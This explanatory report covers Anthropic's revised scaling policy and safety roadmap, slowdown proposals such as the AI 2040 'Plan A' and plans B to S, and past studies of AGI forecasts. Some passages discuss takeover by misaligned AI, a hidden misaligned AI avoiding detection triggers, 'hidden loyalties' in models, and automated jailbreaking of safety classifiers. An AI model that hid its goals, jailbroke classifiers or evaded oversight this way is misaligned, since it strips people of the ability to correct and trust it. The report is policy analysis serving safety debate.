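In February 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets target dates for safety measures such as better protection against the theft of its models. OpenAI, by contrast, has a public deadline for automating its research but does not seem to have one for making that research safe. Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same update that dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, so much of the debate about the roadmap is over whether it makes up for the lost promise.

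### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Each threshold required a set of safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a level of safeguards called ASL-3, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

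Anthropic (2026) explained why it thought it could not continue this alone. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments to act, especially as they had become more interested in competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. RAND describes its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

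Anthropic also argued that pausing could backfire, because less careful developers who continued would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

The promise was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that Anthropic broadened in the policy's second version. The footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

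### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security against state hackers, which Anthropic no longer promises to achieve on its own.

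The threshold most relevant to AGI timelines is automated research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, so computing power would grow 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

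METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed would put the company close to this threshold, but how close depends on the baseline and on what counts as progress. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress from slowing. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so a long argument over whether a model has crossed it may delay a decision when speed matters most.

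Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk, explain why it thinks the benefits justify it, and disclose any roadmap goals it missed. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission.

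Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

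### The goals and their dates

The roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and includes one goal that spans these areas. The table tracks the eight original goals up to the revision of 19 October 2026. It is based on the current roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed.

| Area | Original goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
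|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Start one to three "moonshot" research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed, along with two follow-up projects |
| Security | Make a strong majority of the improvements on a long list | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data centres added |
| Safeguards | Report on how keeping more customer data could help detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Completed, with no follow-up goal |
| Safeguards | Find ways around its own classifiers better than outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
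| Safeguards | Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Alignment | Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Policy | Publish proposals for regulating AI | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Several | Record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |

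In October, Anthropic added two policy goals. By 15 December 2026 it aims to propose how governments could help independent evaluators work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. By 15 January 2027 it aims to publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development.

Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have achieved most of the roadmap's goals by then. But its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027. If the early date proves right, Anthropic could have an automated research team for several months before it finishes the security improvements meant to protect that team from theft and sabotage.

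### Public goals as a forcing function

Anthropic calls the roadmap's targets public goals, "not hard commitments". It can change them, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it has failed to meet them. It hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" that pushes departments with different priorities to do the necessary work.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 at Anthropic, bases this hope on the company's experience with jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. To stop them, engineers had to develop good classifiers, build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff handled complaints and requests for exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the old policy. He thinks people were motivated mostly by knowing that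 the goal was public and that the company's leaders supported it.

He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still provide much of that pressure, although they are a weaker threat than having to stop training models. He also expects specific, achievable goals to motivate people better than the old policy's later requirements. Those were so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope they would not need the rest soon.

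This is a plausible account of how large companies work, but it comes from the person who designed the new system. Anthropic also made an exception to it in May, when it decided not to set another dated goal for data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but outsiders can't see those processes or tell whether they work.

### How Anthropic graded itself

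By Anthropic's own count, it had completed four of the eight original goals by October and retired one, leaving three open.

The jailbreak goal has the best evidence of success. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairs. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months. The result is clear, and Anthropic had largely specified the test in advance. However, the original goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, and the reported comparison used only biological ones. Finding more jailbreaks also makes models safer only if Anthropic fixes them.

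The moonshot projects are harder to judge. One was a prototype for checking that an answer came from a particular trained model, which would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model. Anthropic says it fully achieved this. The other was meant to show how Anthropic's work would change under extreme security, such as keeping computers off outside networks. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It later said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not focused on the physical security in the plan. The delay may well have been the right decision, but the rule against weakening goals is difficult to enforce because almost any missed goal can be explained as a change of priorities.

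Anthropic judged the alignment goal less favourably. Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its AI to behave, remained public, and Anthropic used it in testing models. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, became an important part of the tests. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

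Anthropic presented one change to this goal as a clarification, but it can delay publication. The company originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Since July, the 90 days have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic changed the constitution internally on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would be 30 August instead of 1 April.

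Since Anthropic retired its alignment goal, alignment has been the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a deadline. Anthropic says it is still considering which goals would be most effective, and its alignment tests continue. Dropping a check that finds nothing is also reasonable, but alignment is the area where a failure could matter most if AI takes over research.

Anthropic made all these judgements itself, much as OpenAI assessed its own research intern. Anthropic explained its reasons and kept the old wording available, so readers can see what changed. About once a year, an outside firm is supposed to review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its safety measures worked.

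### Competitors and the pace of development

Version 3 includes three promises that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will at least match their protection, and delay until it does.
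- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to implement, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises would make Anthropic delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is where a binding standard is most needed, according to the race models. Clear leads have also been rare. The second promise is better designed for cooperation because it gives competitors a reason to show that they are careful. But it depends on strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive company could stop it from applying.

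Anthropic made explicit in April that it remains free to pause in other situations. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

Public pressure for a slowdown grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days. In October, Anthropic wrote that its existing policy proposals focused on dangerous deployments, but that governments might also need to target the speed of development directly. It was concerned that automated AI research could outpace governance and safety measures.

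This is an important change of emphasis but a weak commitment, because Anthropic can meet the January 2027 goal by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to make one. Its earlier policy goal called for rules that would not slow AI development in democracies relative to autocracies. A slowdown would probably have to include China to satisfy both goals.

### Was it right to drop the promise?

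Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which might leave it behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause later, which would tempt the company to play down the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more about its plans and models. They preferred the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

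Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar argument. Under the old policy, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the next threshold, because the opposite conclusion could have forced Anthropic to pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects more honest risk assessments now that an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause. He also thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning.

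The change still has a downside. Williams and Freund point out that deploying a model without the promised safeguards would have attracted intense scrutiny, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and then justifies deployment is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not keep up. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

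They suggest some easy ways to make the new policy firmer, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. These seem compatible with nearly all of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause. They also argue that if the underlying problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its efforts so far have had a mixed reception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked draft of its proposed bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

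Other critics doubt that the remaining rules restrict Anthropic much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to weaken their commitments.

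The Center for AI Safety went much further on 18 November, when it organised a public statement against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The next day, Anthropic began selling shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion. *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

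The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, also signed. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading and still disagree about what the company should do instead.

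The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" poorly describes the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. The signatories also do not say whether a company that races but publishes safety goals is better than one that races without publishing any. Anthropic can be more open about the risks than its competitors and still not be safe.

### Will other companies follow?

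Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's original policy. They hoped these companies would also publish roadmaps and Risk Reports, but feared that some would copy only the weaker commitments. It is unclear whether any other company has since published a comparable list of dated safety goals.

Some evidence supports this fear. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a comparison of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The companies all face similar commercial pressure, so this does not show that Anthropic's decision influenced the others. Good safety work also does not require a roadmap. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety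 of outside testers.

Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare companies' roadmaps and press companies with weaker ones to improve. Such comparisons would work best for goals like the jailbreak test, which other developers could run on their own classifiers. It would be much harder to compare two companies that had each made "a strong majority" of the improvements on their own lists.

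## Plans to slow down, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's targets and Anthropic's roadmap describe what each company intends to do. Prescriptive plans start from an outcome their writers want, such as superintelligence being built safely or not at all, and work backward to what governments would have to do first.

### Preventing superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 proposal for a 20-year halt to superintelligence, has three phases. In the first, governments enforce the halt by licensing large AI projects and banning AI that improves other AI or can escape from the computers it runs on. In the second, they build a lasting international oversight system, and in the third, they develop powerful AI that people can control.

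In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence". Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a registered, monitored facility.

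The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if owners could link 100 such clusters efficiently, the clusters would need less than three weeks, so the coalition would also have to look for people combining small clusters.

Members would track chips, inspect each other's facilities and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. The research ban is necessary because algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient every year, a training run at the legal limit would produce a better model than GPT-4 within three years. The coalition could escalate from sanctions to sabotage against a country that refused to stop a dangerous project. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

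### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Its subtitle is "Plan A" because it's "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen started work on the plan and had the final say. His co-authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Romeo Dean and Ryan Greenblatt.

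The AI Futures Project wrote a story partly to test its own policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that the writer of a policy tries to describe a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone could gain by acting differently.

In AI 2027, the leading American company must either keep using an AI that may be misaligned or lose its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might have prevented some risky products earlier in the story, but it wouldn't help with this choice.

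The method also exposed a mistake in Plan A. The writers wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it.

A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder must submit when bidding for a contract. Requiring a blueprint is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee a sound building. A detailed scenario can also make an unlikely future feel likely.

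According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the Plan A scenario, America makes only good choices in it, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario can therefore help to show whether a wise American government could make the plan work, but it isn't evidence that a real American government would try.

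### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

AI is the biggest issue in the story's 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes that the US and China jointly limit AI, and China accepts. Chinese leaders share many of the Americans' fears about AI, and they are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

The two governments first take control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the US, China or countries with close ties to either. The governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.

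Next, the governments find the existing chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the thresholds in H100-equivalents, the scenario's measure of computing power. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their chips first. Within a year, the governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts compare the declared purchases with the declared sales.

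All new training stops during that first year, although companies can keep serving customers with their existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training a new model. This closes a gap that appeared at OpenAI in August 2026, when most of the chips freed by restrictions on one model went to other models.

The chips then go into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. The plan relies on physical security, monitoring and outside testing to keep the AIs inside and show each country what the other is doing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. It would also add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

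Development restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Each country regulates its own companies. Anthropic, Alibaba and other companies continue to compete instead of joining a single world project like GoodAI's "United AI". But they must publish nearly all their research so that rivals and outside auditors can spot unsafe methods or hidden loyalties in a model. Customers' conversations with AI stay private.

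The countries try to get most of their progress from bigger training runs instead of better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. By 2034, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 200 times the roughly 280 million that the declaration threshold implies for the start of the deal.

All this hardware would make a renewed race much faster if the deal collapsed, a problem the plan calls "dry tinder". Its proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them from the other. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them. This is meant to restore the balance that existed before the deal. It might work, but it requires a government to destroy very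 valuable equipment in the middle of a crisis, just when that equipment might seem most useful.

In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field and the countries stop raising the ceiling. They use vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and much else. The economy, which grew by about 50% in 2032, keeps growing rapidly. The share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Fees for using computing power and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend" that reaches about $1 million per American adult by 2035.

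By 2040, researchers are confident that they can align AI. Governments give it some ultimate powers, such as the ability to refuse a reckless nuclear launch, while people continue to decide everyday policy. A careful move to superintelligence follows. The pause can continue past 2040 for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

### Could a hidden project win?

The deal would be useless if either country could secretly build superintelligence first. In the scenario, the governments fail to trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location, mostly because of smuggling and discarded chips. They later find half of these chips in data centres identified from satellite images. To recover the remaining 0.5%, they offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

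The supplement on covert projects makes a similar estimate by another method, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the result as an 80% chance that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the total. Astral Codex Ten uses the more pessimistic figures of 98.5% traced and 1.5% hidden.

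Even with 1.5% of the world's chips, the AI Futures Project calculates, a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. An open race would get there in about a year. The main reason for the difference is the hidden project's shortage of chips. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 0.5% of the world's chips would need 200 years to do what all of them could do in one. The real figure would be much lower, because extra chips bring diminishing returns and the hidden project could copy published research. But the open projects would keep adding computing power, and in 2034 they would have about 40,000 times as much as a hidden project that still had 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

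Ordinary computers would not be much help to someone trying to train a leading model in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the scenario's estimate that training one would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, more than anyone could gather unnoticed.

The writers estimate that a covert Chinese project has a less than 10% chance of winning in their scenario. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of them, gives a higher figure of about 20% for the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on track to do so. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. This is a fair point, since a small chance of success deters cheating only if getting caught has serious consequences.

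The estimate also depends on when the deal starts. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point, because hidden chips could then run AIs that do research. In November, several of the same forecasters said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would be too late for the decade-long estimate to hold.

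### Plans B, C, D and S

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had already ranked plans by the political will they needed. Plan A would use international cooperation to gain ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government would secure one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company would use its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited computing power.

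*AI 2040* uses the same letters but changes some of the plans. In Plan B, the US merges its AI companies' work under the president's control and sabotages China's projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, and a variant called C+ adds regulation inside the US. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Plan S, for "shut it all down", stops the development of more capable AI for at least several years.

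Lifland compared most of these plans in a supplement, which Hamamoto reproduces. The table gives his median estimates if the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the six authors gave for each plan actually happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance of the plan happening |
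|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: US regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The authors did not give Plan S its own probability. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the probability of Plan A or anything similar is put at 5 to 20%. All five authors thought Plan D was the most likely.

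These are rough judgements, and the authors disagree widely. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover in Plan D, while Greenblatt gives 55%. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, but confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. If he is roughly right, an unlikely plan can still be worth promoting, because each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the overall chance of a takeover by nearly half a point.

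The outcome also depends heavily on how well governments carry out a slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments follow the plan well for ten years. The chance falls to 50% with a crude limit on computing power that makes no exception for safety research, and to 20% with no slowdown. Lifland's estimate of 42% for Plan A is much lower, partly because it allows for poor execution.

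The authors find the choice between Plans A and S much closer. They think S might be better, and it is simpler, so regulators would find it harder to get wrong. But they prefer A because they expect any deal to break down eventually. One of them estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown will collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and a 25-year shutdown would have an 82% chance of failing. Past agreements give some reason for this pessimism. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years before the US left, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

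In Plan A, researchers at least use the time to study more advanced AI, so they should know more about alignment if the race resumes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

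### Would governments agree to it?

Many critics say that America would never adopt Plan A. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that the plan depends on the US government changing course and so probably won't happen. But political will could grow as AI has larger effects on people's lives, and governments in a crisis tend to use plans that already exist. Mowshowitz points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns and made huge cash payments that would have seemed impossible a few months earlier. The comparison supports having a plan ready but is less reassuring about the deal itself, because a government could impose a lockdown without a rival's consent.

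China might refuse too. Some critics think it would accept equality with America but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. In the scenario, America gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20% and other countries share the rest. The two countries have the same ceiling on capabilities, but America can run many more copies of its AIs, so "enforced tie" is a generous description. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for more. The scenario's defence is that China would do even worse if America won the race.

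A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different political problem, asking why the government would leave AI in private hands if it is so dangerous that America needs a deal with China. Taking over the companies might be popular, and the US already has legal powers that could help. Replying to another critic, the AI Futures Project said that Plan A does not propose nationalisation and aims to spread power. It also argued that publishing research would let people see how the government used its existing powers. This defends the recommendation but doesn't address whether the government would take over the companies anyway. A government strong enough to enforce Plan A could also drift into something like Plan B, where the president controls a single merged project.

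### Would it be safe, and worth the cost?

Devices can show whether a chip is training a model, but people still have to decide whether the model is safe enough to build. A regulator might approve a weak safety argument because domestic companies are impatient, and an inspector might accept a bribe or miss a warning. In one branch of the story, regulators approve a flawed argument. The plan's main protection is to publish the research, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent experts each have a chance to catch a mistake.

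Publishing research also helps projects that secretly break the rules. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing almost all of it would give outsiders 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions, but would also let covert projects use 38% of the progress in AI. If auditors worked in isolation and could send out only very brief signals, covert projects could use 7% of the progress, but outsiders would learn almost nothing. The paper favors openness over trusting a small group of regulators with decisions this important.

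Some readers suggested destroying chip factories and the machines needed to equip them, instead of building more data centres. This would prevent a build-up of computing power that could fuel rapid AI development, and would leave much less to monitor. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could become powerful in a world that had stopped making them, whereas it would matter little under Plan A because others would have far more. A less drastic version would keep the factories but limit how many chips they make. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that this would be easier to enforce than the published plan's limits on algorithms.

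Critics also worry that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a slowdown would needlessly delay medicines and economic growth and give governments new powers over computing. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks Plan A is anti-authoritarian in intent but would probably lead to authoritarianism. Astral Codex Ten replies that the plan is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion and could still bring a cure for cancer by 2035.

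That reply depends on the economic model behind it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could realistically grow by 50% in a year. Slower growth would weaken the promise of abundance more than the safety argument, which assumes only that AI could become uncontrollable. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

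Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether AI will remain an ordinary technology. He suggests agreeing now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make people on both sides more open to a slowdown. People who expect AI to remain ordinary would lose little by agreeing. But a hidden misaligned AI might not cause any of the chosen events until it was too late, so triggers based on what AI can do would be safer than ones based on the damage it causes.

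### What officials and companies have done

No government or AI company appears to have adopted Plan A. Some company staff have commented on it as individuals. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the plan very thoughtful and liked its emphasis on openness. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that presenting it as a story makes uncertain assumptions look more coherent than they are, and that the plan could expand state power.

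Other people began calling for a slower pace. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Neither is good evidence that the plan influenced people, because the Hugging Face incident and faster AI research gave them other reasons to worry.

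The proposals changed order in August, and now suggest that the US might start with rules at home and then invite China to match them. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. The options include a temporary pause, a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research, and a requirement that companies spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they make public. Domestic rules need no treaty, so the government could adopt them sooner, but they would not reassure Americans who think China would catch up.

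On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He asked for much more openness from AI companies and proposed cutting the share of their computing power that they use for AI research from around half to roughly 10%. This would be a large cut at first, but the amount used for research could still grow with a company's total supply. If that supply grew by a factor of 3.75 a year, in line with recent trends in investment and prices, then after about 15 months 10% of it would equal the half used for research today.

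## How forecasts and scenarios have been assessed

The value of a plan often depends on the timeline it assumes. For example, a deal to slow AI down in 2029 would come too late if AI can do its own research in 2027. Researchers have been assessing AI timelines since at least 2012. They have found good reasons to distrust any single date, but they have also made mistakes.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

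*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year. A few predictions were for AI somewhat above or below human level, and he used their dates unchanged.

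Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, which made up 34% of the predictions labelled "expert" and 39% of the rest. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, as only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

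Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at predicting AGI. Psychologists have found that expert judgement works best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AGI may wait decades. They also thought it much easier to predict the results of hard work and money than to predict a new insight. In 2012, for example, mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

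However, the comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. In May 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was made. The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison.

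Armstrong then regrouped the data by the type of person making the prediction:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

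Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* but argued that the case against trusting expert dates still held, because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychological research still applied. His argument is fair, but a habitual answer can turn out to be right. A prediction of "16 to 25 years" made in 2012 meant a date between 2028 and 2037, which many forecasters would now consider reasonable or even late.

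### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. Its *FAQ* lists four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two asked almost identical questions of people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the second, which ran from June to August 2022.

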